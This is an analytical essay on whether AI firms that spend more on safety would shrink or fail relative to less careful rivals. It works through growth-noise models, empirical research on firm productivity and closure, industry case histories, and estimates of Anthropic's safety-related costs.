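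The compounding argument was right that a careful firm with a growth gap of 0.02 would typically be 82% of its rival's size after ten years. But the range of outcomes is very wide, with about a one in three chance that the careful firm would be either less than a sixth or more than four times its rival's size.

The gap is also hard to see in a market of five equal firms. If all five have independent growth noise of 0.35 and one has a growth rate 0.02 lower than the others, that firm has a 16% chance of being the largest after ten years and a 24% chance of being the smallest. Without the gap, both chances would be 20%.

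Sutton tested a similar random walk with no growth gap, using the square roots of market shares instead of logarithms. Starting from the fifth year of the data, the model predicted that the second-largest firm would overtake the leader within 15 years in 14.7 of the 45 industries. This happened in 11, which is within the range expected by chance.

The random walk fitted less well in another test. In 18 industries, the top two firms had already changed places once. The random walk predicted that in nine of them the firms would change places again in the second half of the remaining years, but they did in only five. Some leaders therefore probably had a lasting advantage, though the test doesn't show whether it came from lower costs.

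Actual growth also has more extreme years than a bell curve would produce. In the American data, a company's yearly sales rose or fell by a factor of more than 150 about once in a thousand cases. If such rare changes account for much of σ, growth in ordinary years varies less than σ implies, and a small growth gap would become visible somewhat sooner than in the table.

### An effective population of sixteen

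The random walk can also tell us how large an urn would match two firms with firm-wide luck. Kimura included both kinds of luck in one formula. If a type has a share x of the population, then the variance of the change in x over one generation is:

σ²x²(1 − x)² + x(1 − x)/N

The first term comes from luck that affects every member of a type together, and the second from drift. (Each member counts once here, so Kimura's 2N becomes N.)

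Suppose a generation lasts a year and the two firms have equal shares, so x is one half. The first term is then σ²/16 and the second is 1/(4N). They are equal when N is 4/σ², which is 16 if σ is 0.5. With firm-wide luck of this size, the market shares of two equal firms therefore fluctuate as much as the shares of two colours in an urn of sixteen balls, even if the firms have a million customers between them. The separate decisions of those customers add only as much variation as raising σ from 0.5 to 0.500004.

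Biologists can find the same discrepancy. *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions* (2015) warns that if researchers use drift alone to explain how quickly types disappear in a changing environment, their estimate of the effective population size can be orders of magnitude below the actual number of organisms.

For our two firms, multiplying the effective population size by the disadvantage gives 0.32 for a growth gap of 0.02, 0.75 for a gap of 0.047 and 3.2 for a gap of 0.2. Selection is therefore weak with the smallest gap but mostly decides the outcome with the largest.

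This also resolves the earlier difficulty with slow turnover, where a ten-year generation gave the growth gap more time to accumulate. Over ten years, a gap of 0.02 becomes 0.2, but the variance also grows tenfold, so the effective population falls from 16 to 1.6. The product is still 0.32, so the strength of selection relative to luck does not depend on the generation length we choose.

However, the urn of sixteen matches the two firms only when their shares are about equal:

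| Careful firm's market share | Typical yearly change from firm-wide luck | Typical yearly change from drift among sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |
| 10% | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |

Drift can easily eliminate a type with a 1% share, but firm-wide luck has a smaller effect on a firm's share as that share shrinks. In the random walk, therefore, neither firm ever reaches zero, although one may come to hold nearly the whole market. Kimura called the corresponding result in genetics "quasi-fixation".

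A firm disappears only if we set a size at which it leaves the market. Suppose it leaves when it shrinks to a tenth of its rival's size. If the two firms start at equal size and the growth gap is 0.02, the careful firm outlasts its rival 41% of the time, and the contest takes 21 years on average. If firms stay until they are a hundredth of their rival's size, the contest takes 81 years. That leaves more time for the effect of the growth gap to accumulate, so the careful firm wins only 32% of the time.

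Firm-wide luck also makes it easier for a tiny firm to grow large. If customers switch independently, a newcomer with one customer out of a million and no advantage or disadvantage has a one-in-a-million chance of eventually serving the whole market. With firm-wide luck and a σ of 0.5, Danino and Shnerb's formula gives a chance of about one in 200. The chance is higher because a small firm can double in a good year instead of winning customers one at a time. For the same reason, a careful firm that has fallen far behind may still recover.

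### Shocks that cancel and shocks that reverse

A shortage of chips that shrinks two firms by 30% leaves the ratio of their sizes unchanged. This makes σ smaller than the swings in each firm's revenue would suggest. If both firms have growth noise f, and the correlation between them is ρ, the noise in the difference is:

σ = f × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose f is 0.5. If the firms' luck is uncorrelated, σ is 0.71, and a growth gap of 0.02 takes 1,250 years to equal the noise. A correlation of 0.5 reduces σ to 0.5 and the time to 625 years. With a correlation of 0.9, σ is 0.22 and the time is 125 years. If all the firms rise and fall together, a market can therefore be very turbulent and still give a careful firm little protection.

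The correlation can also be negative, if customers who leave one firm mostly go to the other. Sutton found almost no correlation between yearly changes in the top two firms' market shares across all 45 industries, but a clear negative one in the four most concentrated. This could easily happen in frontier AI, where a customer who leaves one company has few others to choose from. σ would then be larger, and it would take longer to distinguish a small growth gap from luck.

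It also matters whether the effects of luck last. In the random walk, a firm that has a bad year regains what it lost only through later luck. But a company whose new model disappoints may recover as soon as it releases a better one.

If every random gain or loss disappeared by the following year, the difference in the firms' growth could still have a standard deviation of 0.5, but the noise in their relative size would no longer build up. A growth gap of 0.02 a year would then add up to as much as the noise after σ/δ, or 25 years, instead of 625. The careful firm's chance of being ahead after ten years would be 34% instead of 45%. If only half of each gain or loss disappeared by the following year, the growth gap would take 125 years to match the noise.

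Luck can also persist, as when a popular product brings in new customers for several years in a row. In Danino and Shnerb's model, making good and bad spells last twice as long doubles the strength of the noise, which would turn 625 years into 1,250. Sutton found that changes in the gap between the top two Japanese firms had no significant tendency to continue or reverse, as an ordinary random walk predicts. AI companies might differ from those firms in either direction, since their technical leads are brief but their customers may be loyal.

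## How much efficiency explains firm growth

All these calculations assume that an extra cost slows a firm's growth. Economists have tested this by comparing the efficiency and growth of tens of thousands of manufacturers, and they find a weak link.

Studies usually report the share of the variance in firm growth that efficiency explains. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, this share makes efficiency sound like a better predictor of growth than it is. If efficiency explains 4% of the variance, knowing every firm's efficiency reduces the typical error in predicting growth by only 2%.

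### Efficient firms earn more but hardly grow faster

*Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues) covers Italian manufacturers from 1991 to 2004 and French ones from 1989 to 2004, all with at least 20 employees. It measures efficiency by labour productivity, which is value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in inputs) per employee. More productive firms grew faster in nearly every industry. But productivity explained only about 3% to 5% of the variance in growth, according to *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015).

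That figure may be too low. The formula in the earlier study, as written, gives productivity's share of all the variance in growth, which averages about 12% in both countries. Bottazzi and colleagues read it as a share of only the explained variance, which reduces their estimate by roughly three-quarters. Even at 12%, knowing a firm's productivity would reduce the typical error in predicting its growth by only 6%.

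Bottazzi and colleagues also tested the two steps by which efficiency is supposed to cause growth. Productive firms were clearly more profitable, but profitable firms grew only slightly faster than others. The weak link between profit and growth is a problem for the argument that thin margins magnify a small cost gap, because that argument assumes firms pay for growth out of profit.

However, a factor can explain little of the variance in growth and still matter in the long run. Suppose one firm in five grows more slowly than the rest by 0.02 a year, and random noise in each firm's yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.35. The gap explains only about a two-thousandth of the variance in yearly growth, yet it would halve the slower firm's relative size in 35 years. To judge the long-run effect, we need to know how much more slowly a less profitable firm grows.

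In the typical industry that Bottazzi and colleagues studied, firms with a profit margin one percentage point lower had sales growth 0.7 to 0.8 points lower in the same year. At that rate, an extra cost of 2% of revenue would reduce growth by about 1.5 points. When they averaged the figures over periods of four or five years, the typical effect was roughly half as large, which implies a reduction of 0.6 to 0.9 points.

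This is close to what the retained-profits model predicts for slow-growing firms. If rivals have a 10% margin and grow by 3% a year, the model predicts a growth gap of 0.006. So these results don't refute the model, which predicts a much larger gap for firms that grow as fast as AI companies. But the results suggest that in an ordinary industry, a 2% cost gap leads to a growth gap well below 0.02.

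### Levels and changes

Dosi and colleagues used a larger sample of 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, the UK and the US, mostly covering 2000 to 2007. They compared firms within each of 22 industries. The table shows averages across those industries.

| | France | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,371 | 7,296 | 10,428 | 3,049 |
| Standard deviation of yearly sales growth | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
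| Standard deviation of log productivity | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Variance in growth explained by productivity | 19% | 18% | 14% | 15% |
| Part due to productivity levels | under 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| Part due to productivity changes | 18% | 17% | 12% | 12% |
| Variance explained by other lasting differences between firms | 22% | 48% | 25% | 36% |

Productivity varies widely among firms in the same industry. In the UK, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average productivity produces more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below. Yet a firm's productivity level is almost no help in predicting whether it will grow faster than others. Nearly all of productivity's explanatory power comes from changes, meaning that firms grow faster in years when their productivity improves relative to that of other firms.

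This is a serious problem for the compounding argument. The replicator equation, as we used it for the careful firm, implies that a firm with permanently higher costs loses market share every year. In these data, a firm loses market share mainly in the year it becomes less productive.

To apply this to the careful firm, we need to convert its extra cost into lost productivity. Suppose a firm spends $60 on bought-in inputs for every $100 of sales, so its value added is $40. If it spends another $2 on computing power for safety tests, its value added falls by 5%, to $38. That is only about a tenth of the standard deviation in productivity between firms.

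In the typical industry, a 1% fall in relative productivity went with sales growth about 0.2 percentage points lower. A 5% fall would therefore lower the careful firm's growth by about one point in the year it introduced the tests, and growth would then return to normal. Ten years later, the firm would be about 1% smaller than an otherwise identical rival. If it had instead grown 2 points more slowly every year, it would be 18% smaller. But if the firm raised its safety budget faster than its rivals every year, it would keep shrinking relative to them.

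Productivity levels mattered most in the US, where they explained 3% of the variance in firm growth. Even there, this means a firm with 5% lower productivity would grow more slowly by at most about 0.005 a year.

The true effect of productivity may be smaller still. Value added is calculated from sales, so an unexpectedly good year raises both growth and measured productivity, even if the firm has not become more efficient. Dosi and colleagues also point out that they could not control for research spending or firms' age, so they probably overstate productivity's effect.

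The same study also split each industry's productivity growth into changes within firms and shifts between firms, as in Price's equation, weighting each firm by its share of the industry's employment. In the typical industry, shifts towards more productive firms accounted for 10% of the growth in France, 9% in the US and 6% in the UK. In Germany the figure was slightly negative. The rest came from improvements within firms. If safety practices follow the same pattern, they will change mostly because firms revise them, and seldom because careful firms shrink.

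### Large firms and the most productive firms

Frontier AI firms are much larger than most manufacturers, so the results for large firms are more relevant to them. Dosi and colleagues repeated their analysis for firms with fewer than 250 employees and for larger ones. In the typical American industry, productivity explained 19% of the variance in growth among small firms and 13% among large ones. The figures were 16% and 9% in the UK. They were about equal in France, and in Germany productivity explained more among large firms (24%) than among small ones (13%). Being large may weaken the link between efficiency and growth, but the evidence is mixed.

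Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used corporate tax records and found that firms with middling productivity grew fastest, while both the least and the most productive grew more slowly. Above the productivity level at which growth peaked, a slightly less productive firm would tend to grow faster than a slightly more productive one.

But Yang and colleagues measured growth by fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, instead of sales. Slides from an earlier version of the study, *Dispersion de la productivité et croissance des entreprises au Canada*, suggest one reason for the downward slope. The 10% of firms with the most capital per worker had median productivity of $70,171, compared with $30,773 for the 10% with the least. The firms with the most capital per worker invested less in new capital, though, and may already have had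 most of the equipment they needed. Frontier AI firms already have a great deal of capital and are still rushing to buy more, so the Canadian pattern probably does not apply to them.

### Why the tests may understate the effect of costs

One objection is that many firms in these samples do not compete with each other. Dosi and colleagues note that Fiat, Audi and Ferrari belong to the same industry in their data but sell to different customers. Efficiency relative to close competitors could affect a firm's growth a great deal even if efficiency relative to the whole industry does not. This might also explain why changes in productivity predicted growth better than levels did. If Fiat becomes more efficient, it can win customers from other makers of small cars, regardless of how its productivity compares with Ferrari's.

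Bottazzi and colleagues used narrower industries and still found a weak link between efficiency and growth, but they mostly left out industries with fewer than 100 firms. So none of these tests covers a market with five close competitors. Frontier AI firms compete for many of the same customers, so costs could matter more among them than among manufacturers.

Labour productivity is also a poor measure of cost. If a firm with low costs cuts its prices to win customers, its sales grow, but its value added per worker may fall. It would then look inefficient in the data because it was using its cost advantage. In addition, many US companies do not report their wage bills, so Dosi and colleagues estimated them from industry averages. Errors of this kind usually make a real relationship look weaker.

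Firms may also choose not to grow. Bottazzi and colleagues suggest that many have considerable freedom in how much they invest and expand, and that some settle for acceptable results. An efficient family company, for example, may be content with its size. Frontier AI firms are hardly content with theirs, so their profits might lead to growth more reliably.

Lasting differences between firms that are unrelated to measured productivity account for the largest explained part of the variance in growth over the period. These differences could include better products, more capable managers or greater ambition. If so, much of what we have called luck would be lasting strength or weakness. The growth noise would then be smaller than it seems, and weaker firms would fall behind more predictably.

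Some of these differences are probably luck too. If growth were entirely random, firms' six-year averages would still differ, and these differences would account for about a sixth of the variance. With three years of data, they would account for about a third. This may partly explain why the figure is so high in Germany, where the sample has only about four years of productivity data per firm.

If the differences are all real, though, the careful firm's future depends mostly on whether it has these other strengths, and an extra cost of 2% is still a small part of the total.

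### Whether growth is random or only looks random

Paul Geroski's survey *The Growth of Firms in Theory and in Practice* concluded that most studies find that firm size follows a random walk. Knudsen, Levinthal and Winter (2017) point out in *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* that this is odd, because firms differ persistently in what they can do. Firms with low costs should therefore keep outgrowing those with high costs, but growth data do not show this.

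One dispute about whether firm growth is random began with a study of new businesses in Britain. In *Growth Paths and Survival Chances*, Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2011) tracked the businesses through bank records and found that every possible growth path was about equally common. A business that had done well in one year was not noticeably more likely to do well in the next. The version published in 2013 compares a new firm to a gambler whose wins and losses are random, but whose chance of staying in the game depends on how much money is left.

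Derbyshire and Garnsey (2014), in *Firm growth and the illusion of randomness*, objected to treating entrepreneurship as gambling and argued that the methods used to study growth can make it look random. Coad, Frankish and colleagues (2015) defended their position with further evidence in *Are firm growth paths random?*, and Derbyshire and Garnsey (2015) replied again under the same main title.

A simple example supports the objection. Suppose we record only whether a firm grows faster or slower than a typical rival each year. Over four years there are sixteen possible paths, and if growth is random, each has a probability of 6.25%. If the firm instead grows more slowly by an average of 0.02 a year, and the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the probability of four bad years in a row is 7.1% and that of four good ones is 5.5%. Most researchers would call these paths equally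 common, but after a century the same gap would typically leave the firm at 14% of its rival's size.

Van Witteloostuijn and Kolkman (2019), in *Is firm growth random?*, compared ordinary regression with a more flexible machine-learning method on the same firms. The regression explained 5% to 6% of the variance in growth, and the machine-learning method explained 16% to 23%. Growth is therefore less random than the simplest tests suggest, though most of the variance remained unexplained.

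Having more information about a firm does not always make its growth easier to predict. In a ten-year study of 6,579 new British businesses, Coad, Frankish and colleagues found that growth became harder to predict as the businesses aged, while survival became easier.

It may not matter much to the careful firm who is right. Unpredictable growth has the same effect in our calculations whether it comes from pure chance or from a complicated process that nobody understands, as long as the cause is unrelated to safety spending. Evidence that some firms are better than others year after year would change the calculations.

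### Long leads among identical firms

Jerker Denrell showed in 2004 that a long period of success, which looks like such evidence, can easily arise by chance. He considered firms that start out identical and whose resources then change at random. Each change lasts, so a firm that gets ahead by luck begins the next year ahead. In one version, the firms' costs follow a random walk, and some firms stay more profitable than others for long periods.

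Chance alone can keep one of two identical firms ahead for years. If their relative size follows a random walk, the same firm leads in all ten years of a decade 35% of the time, compared with only 0.2% if a separate coin toss decided the leader each year. However long we watch, the firm that leads at the halfway point has about an even chance of staying ahead until the end.

If one of the two firms is careful, with a growth gap of 0.02 and a σ of 0.5, the careless firm leads in every year of the decade 20% of the time, and the careful firm does so 15% of the time. Without any growth gap, the careless firm would still lead for all ten years 18% of the time, so seeing it do so is very weak evidence that safety spending held its rival back.

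*Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* argues that people persistently underestimate random variation. It also points out that if growth is nearly random, we cannot learn much about what causes it by studying the fastest-growing firms.

### How long success must last

In 2012 Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed asked how long a company must perform well before we can rule out chance. They ranked American public companies by performance each year from 1965 to 2008, then compared the results with those of imaginary companies that moved between ranks at random, with odds that depended only on their current rank. More real companies stayed near the top for long periods than chance would produce, so some firms seem to have lasting advantages.

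The time required depends on how often firms change places. Suppose that, by chance alone, whichever firm is first has an 80% probability of staying first the next year. A firm would have to lead for 15 years in a row before the probability of such a run fell below 5%. It would take 30 years if the yearly probability were 90%, and six years if it were 50%.

The record needed to make luck an unlikely explanation also gets longer as we look at more firms. If 100 firms start in the top group and each has an 80% chance of staying there every year, about 13 will have an unbroken ten-year record by luck. The chance of even one lucky unbroken record falls below 5% only after about 35 years.

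ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so no company has led the market it created for even six years. A lead long enough to rule out chance would show that a company has some lasting advantage, but not whether that advantage is a smaller safety budget, better researchers or cheaper computing power.

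## Whether firms fail from high costs or bad luck

Unlike a firm that falls behind, a firm that closes cannot catch up later. If a small extra cost made closing much more likely, the careful firm might close long before its slower growth noticeably affected its size.

### Levinthal's random walk

Daniel Levinthal set out the best-known model of failure by bad luck in *Random Walks and Organizational Mortality* (1991). Each firm starts with a stock of resources, such as cash. Every year the stock grows or shrinks by a random percentage, and the firm closes if the stock falls below a minimum. Firms can differ in ability, but Levinthal wrote that competence "does not fundamentally alter the stochastic nature of the process" (quoted in Coad, Frankish and colleagues, *Predicting new venture survival and growth*, 2016).

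Let μ be the firm's average yearly growth in logarithms, σ the standard deviation of that growth, and x the logarithm of the firm's resources divided by the minimum. (σ is the noise in one firm's growth here, not in the difference between two firms.) If μ is positive, the chance that the firm ever fails is:

e^(−2μx/σ²)

If μ is zero or negative, the firm is certain to fail eventually.

Suppose the careful firm has four careless rivals that each grow by 0.30 a year on average, with a σ of 0.6, and every firm has four times the minimum resources. Then x is ln 4, or 1.386, and each rival has a 9.9% chance of ever failing. A growth gap of 0.02 lowers the careful firm's average growth to 0.28 and raises its chance of failing to 11.6%. If the firms' luck is independent, the chance that at least one rival fails is 34%, about three times the careful firm's risk.

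Extra resources affect a firm's chance of failing much more than the growth gap does. A firm with sixteen times the minimum can fail only if its resources first fall by three-quarters, to four times the minimum, and then fall by three-quarters again. Each fall has a 9.9% chance, so the chance of both is about 1%. The careful firm could offset its growth gap by starting with just 10% more resources than its rivals.

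A rival has a 4.6% chance of failing in its first three years and a 9.0% chance over ten years, so about half of the risk comes early. The careful firm's ten-year chance is 10.3%. Firms that survive the early years have usually built up enough resources to get through a bad year, so older firms fail less often even if none of them has learned anything. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* cites Levinthal's model among several in which chance produces patterns that people had attributed to systematic causes.

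The model assumes that firms keep everything they earn, unlike the profit-maximising firms in Dutta and Radner's model.

### Why a small gap matters more in a calm industry

A growth gap of δ multiplies the chance of failure by e^(2δx/σ²), as long as the careful firm's average growth stays positive. The multiplier depends heavily on how erratic growth is, but not on how fast the industry grows. In the table below, every firm starts with four times the minimum and the growth gap is 0.02.

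| Rivals' average growth | σ | Chance that a rival ever fails | Chance that the careful firm ever fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.6 | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.1% | 12.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 25% | 100% |

In the third row, the gap quadruples the risk. In the last row, it eliminates the careful firm's growth, so the firm is certain to fail eventually, although it has an even chance of surviving for more than a century. An extra cost that hardly matters while AI is growing fast and unpredictably could therefore endanger a firm if growth became slower and steadier.

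The model also takes the minimum as given, but in practice someone decides when to give up. Coad and colleagues mention research by Javier Gimeno and others, who found that owners with attractive alternatives may close a business while it still has money. Owners who value the work for its own sake tend to carry on longer. Suppose the careful firm's founders would continue until their resources fell to half the level at which their rivals would quit. With the figures in the first row, their firm's chance of failing would be 3.9%, well below the rivals' 9.9%. But this helps only if the firm's lenders and investors are willing to continue for as long as the founders are.

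### British start-ups

The ten-year study of British start-ups by Coad and colleagues tested Levinthal's model. The 6,579 businesses all started trading in the same quarter of 2004 and banked with Barclays, so the researchers could track the money coming in. The businesses were tiny, with median first-year sales of £38,712. About half closed within three years and more than 80% within ten. Average growth was negative in every year, and in Levinthal's model a firm with negative average growth always fails eventually.

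Facts about the founders, the business and its bank account explained between 27% and 37% of the variation in growth in the second year, depending on the version of the analysis, but only 13% to 22% by the tenth. For survival, the share explained rose from about 15% to between 26% and 36%.

In Levinthal's model, a firm's survival becomes easier to predict as it ages. The same happened when Coad and colleagues simulated 50,000 firms whose growth was entirely random. Over time, some firms accumulated large reserves while others remained close to the minimum, so it was fairly obvious which were in danger.

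Growth became harder to predict over time because businesses that were about to close often shrank in predictable ways, and there were fewer of them as the years passed. Among businesses that lasted all ten years, growth was about as hard to predict at the end as at the beginning. Most of the researchers' ability to predict growth came from bank account data, including how much monthly income varied and how often the business exceeded its overdraft limit. Without that data, they could explain only 3% to 7% of the variation in growth.

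These results fit the idea that resources determine survival, but they don't show why some businesses had more resources than others. An overdraft could be due to high costs or to a customer who didn't pay, and the study did not measure costs. It also counted every closure, including those of owners who had found something better to do.

Coad and colleagues also found, in their 2011 study of growth paths, which followed over 5,000 start-ups for six years, that past growth improved a business's chances of survival even among businesses of the same current size. This is awkward for Levinthal's model, because only current size would matter if growth were a pure random walk and size measured resources well. Perhaps sales are a poor measure of resources, or perhaps the businesses that had grown were better in some lasting way, in which case selection is less random than the model implies.

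### Which firms close

Most studies of closure, like those of growth, measure efficiency by revenue rather than physical output, which can hide the effect of costs. Suppose two concrete plants use the same amount of labour and materials. One makes 110 loads and sells them for $9.50 each, and the other makes 100 and sells them for $10.45. Both take in $1,045, so they look equally efficient, although the first makes 10% more concrete from the same inputs. The second earns as much because its customers will pay more per load.

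In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries where they could observe prices and quantities separately. They found that efficient plants tend to charge less, so earlier work had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand on survival and underestimated both. They also found that demand affected survival more than efficiency did.

This is some of the best evidence that markets remove high-cost producers, but it also suggests that a careful firm with a popular product could survive with higher costs than its rivals. The evidence comes from manufacturing plants, and a plant making a standard product has few ways to win customers other than price and location. An AI company can also win them with a better model.

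*Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* (Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri, 2017) found weaker selection among American businesses founded in 2004. The study followed 980 of them until 2011 and ranked them each year by labour productivity and by profit margin. The table shows the share of each group that closed in an average year.

| Rank | Closed, ranked by productivity | Closed, ranked by profit margin |
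|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| Second fifth | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Middle fifth | 6.6% | 5.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Highest fifth | 4.3% | 5.7% |

The least productive firms were about twice as likely to close as the most productive, but more than 90% of the least productive survived any given year. About 29% of the firms that closed had been in the top two fifths for productivity, compared with the 40% we would expect if productivity made no difference.

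With firm size, industry, location and year held constant, productivity explained about 6% of the variation in closures. Profit margins explained less than 1% and had no statistically significant effect. The state where a firm was located explained about 20%, though some of that is probably coincidence, because the analysis estimated a separate effect for each state from relatively few closures.

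In our earlier example, an extra cost of 2% of revenue reduced productivity by 5%. In the American data, a firm with 5% lower productivity was less than 1% more likely to close. For an average firm, that would raise the yearly risk of closing from 6.5% to about 6.55% and lower the chance of surviving ten years from 51.1% to 50.8%. These estimates rely on associations, so the true effect of cost could be larger or smaller.

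However, one finding supports the view that permanent costs matter. Closure depended on a firm's level of productivity and hardly on recent changes in it, whereas growth depended almost entirely on those changes, as it did among the established manufacturers. A firm with a permanent extra cost might therefore grow normally after the first year but still face a slightly higher risk of closing every year.

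Other studies differ on when costs matter. Dosi and colleagues cite research on French manufacturers in which profitability was the main influence on survival and mattered more as firms aged. They also cite a study in which higher productivity reduced the risk of closure only once a product was old and firms competed mainly on efficiency. Frontier AI is still at an early stage by that standard. In Dosi and colleagues' own data, productivity was less closely linked to growth in high-tech and concentrated industries than elsewhere, but too few firms closed to tell whether the same was true of survival.

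They also left out firms that merged or were sold, because a sale is often a sign of success. In AI, however, a careful firm could easily disappear by being sold.

### Hard disk drives

Nearly all this evidence comes from industries with many firms. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes Mitsuru Igami's research on hard disk drives, an industry that at times had several dozen manufacturers and gradually shrank to four. Only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba remain today.

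The leading manufacturer changed several times over forty years. Igami's work suggests one reason. When an established firm launches a new type of drive, it loses some sales of its older drives. A newcomer has no older drives to protect, so it has more reason to innovate. Even a manufacturer with low costs could therefore lose its position by making the wrong type of drive.

IBM, which introduced the hard disk in 1956, agreed to sell its disk business to Hitachi in 2002 for about $2 billion. The business was losing money, and many customers had complained that one of its popular desktop drives kept failing. Prices were also falling quickly across the industry, so we can't tell from the losses alone whether IBM's costs were unusually high. IBM could have afforded to keep going, but decided the business was no longer worth it.

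Western Digital survived a shock that looked much worse. In October 2011, floods in Thailand stopped production at the factories that made most of its drives, and its shipments fell by about half in the following quarter. But the resulting shortage raised prices so much that the company still made a profit. When an industry has only a few manufacturers, a disaster that reduces its output can raise prices enough to offset part of the loss.

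### Memory chips

The same floods contributed to the failure of Elpida, a Japanese company that combined the memory chip businesses of NEC, Hitachi and later Mitsubishi Electric. Computer makers could not get enough hard disks, so they bought fewer memory chips.

Memory makers sell nearly identical products, and new factories are so expensive that firms keep producing during a slump even if they lose money. Elpida needed government help in 2009. Memory prices then collapsed in 2011, when Elpida had large debts to repay, and it filed for bankruptcy protection in February 2012. Its American rival Micron bought it in 2013, which left Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron with nearly all of the market.

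Elpida's costs were high by then, but mostly for reasons outside its control. The yen had risen from about 120 to the dollar in 2007 to fewer than 80 in late 2011, while the South Korean won had fallen, which helped Samsung and Hynix. If Elpida paid half its costs in yen, the exchange rate alone would have raised its total costs in dollars by more than a quarter. Bad luck therefore caused much of Elpida's cost disadvantage, so the two explanations overlap in this case. Elpida's disadvantage was more than ten times the careful firm's 2% cost disadvantage.

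A gap of 2% has a much smaller effect, even in a slump. Suppose two memory makers each have cash worth 40% of a year's revenue. One loses 20% of revenue a year, and the costlier one loses 22%. The first can survive for 24 months and the second for nearly 22. The extra cost decides the outcome only if the slump ends in the roughly two months between those points.

Elpida might have survived if its lenders had waited. Fifteen months after its bankruptcy, the yen had fallen back to about 100 to the dollar and memory prices were rising sharply. Hynix had come close to failure a decade earlier, but its creditors rescued it and its board turned down a sale to Micron. In early 2025, Hynix overtook Samsung in sales of the type of memory Elpida had made.

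### Wide-body airliners

In the 1970s, four Western companies sold two-aisle (wide-body) airliners. Lockheed stopped making its only wide-body, the TriStar, in the 1980s, and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving Boeing and Airbus.

Lockheed's main shock came in 1971, before the TriStar had carried any paying passengers. Rolls-Royce, the only supplier of the TriStar's engines, went bankrupt because the engine had cost far more to develop than expected. Both companies needed government help, and the delay gave McDonnell Douglas's rival DC-10 a head start. The 1973 oil crisis and the recession that followed then reduced demand for large aircraft. Lockheed built 250 TriStars, about half the estimated number needed to break even.

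We know more about Lockheed's costs than Elpida's, because the economist Lanier Benkard later analysed the labour hours that went into each TriStar. The hours fell as workers gained experience, but rose again after weak demand led Lockheed to cut production and lose some of that experience. Lockheed was a high-cost producer when it left the market, partly because of its earlier bad luck.

Spending on safety does not seem to have made Lockheed's TriStar unprofitable, even though the TriStar sold fewer planes than a rival with a dangerous fault, the McDonnell Douglas DC-10. A cargo door came off a DC-10 over Ontario in 1972, and McDonnell Douglas and the regulator agreed on repairs without a mandatory order. Two years later, the same fault caused a crash near Paris that killed 346 people. McDonnell Douglas still sold 446 DC-10s, including 60 military tankers, compared with 250 TriStars, but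 it did not last as an independent company.

### Why these cases cannot settle the matter

In Levinthal's model, successful and unsuccessful firms can look very different even if they started out the same. If bad luck ruins a firm whose growth averages 0.30 a year, its history looks like that of a firm whose growth averages −0.30. Such a firm takes an average of 4.6 years to fail if it starts with four times the minimum resources. A careful firm that failed would take about five years, and its growth would seem to have averaged −0.28. Someone studying both failures would see years of decline in each and might well blame the careful firm's safety budget.

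IBM, Elpida and Lockheed are also famous exits with dramatic causes. A list of such cases will exaggerate the role of shocks, because a firm that slowly loses money and sells its factory attracts less attention. The cases show how costs and luck can combine, but not how often either one is decisive.

To measure the effect of a small cost gap, we would need data on a great many firms, including the survivors. In our first example, the chance of ever failing was 9.9% for careless firms and 11.6% for careful ones. With those chances, we would have to know the fate of about 2,800 firms of each kind before the expected difference in failure rates was twice its standard error. All three industries together have probably never had more than a few hundred firms.

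## Cost gaps and revenue swings among frontier AI firms

Frontier AI firms are too few and too young for a study of failure rates. But Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed enough to roughly compare the cost of safety work with the swings in their revenue.

### What safety work costs to run

No frontier AI firm seems to publish its total spending on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic, which he runs, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to the risks of AI, but gives no number. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

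We therefore have to add up smaller items. For scale, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about $68 billion a year, so a cost gap of 2% would be about $1.4 billion.

The best-documented extra cost is that of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons of mass destruction. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that the filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and led it to refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 it described a version that runs a light check on every exchange and a check that needs more computing only on suspicious ones. This version adds about 1% to computing and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests.

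If Anthropic spends 40% of its revenue on running models for customers, which is a guess, the first version of the filters would cost 9.5% of revenue and the later one 0.4%. Better engineering removed nearly all of the cost in about a year. A rival that runs similar filters has a similar cost, so the gap between the two firms would be even smaller.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects from the teams that make its models more capable (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Even if each employee costs the company $2 million a year, the total is about $200 million, or 0.3% of revenue. The larger loss may be the work they would otherwise have done, whose value nobody has estimated.

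In April, Anthropic also limited access to Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to participants in a programme called Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic would cover the first $100 million of the participants' costs, which is about 0.15% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The sales it gave up by restricting the model could be worth much more, although early estimates suggested it might charge participants about five times as much as for its previous model.

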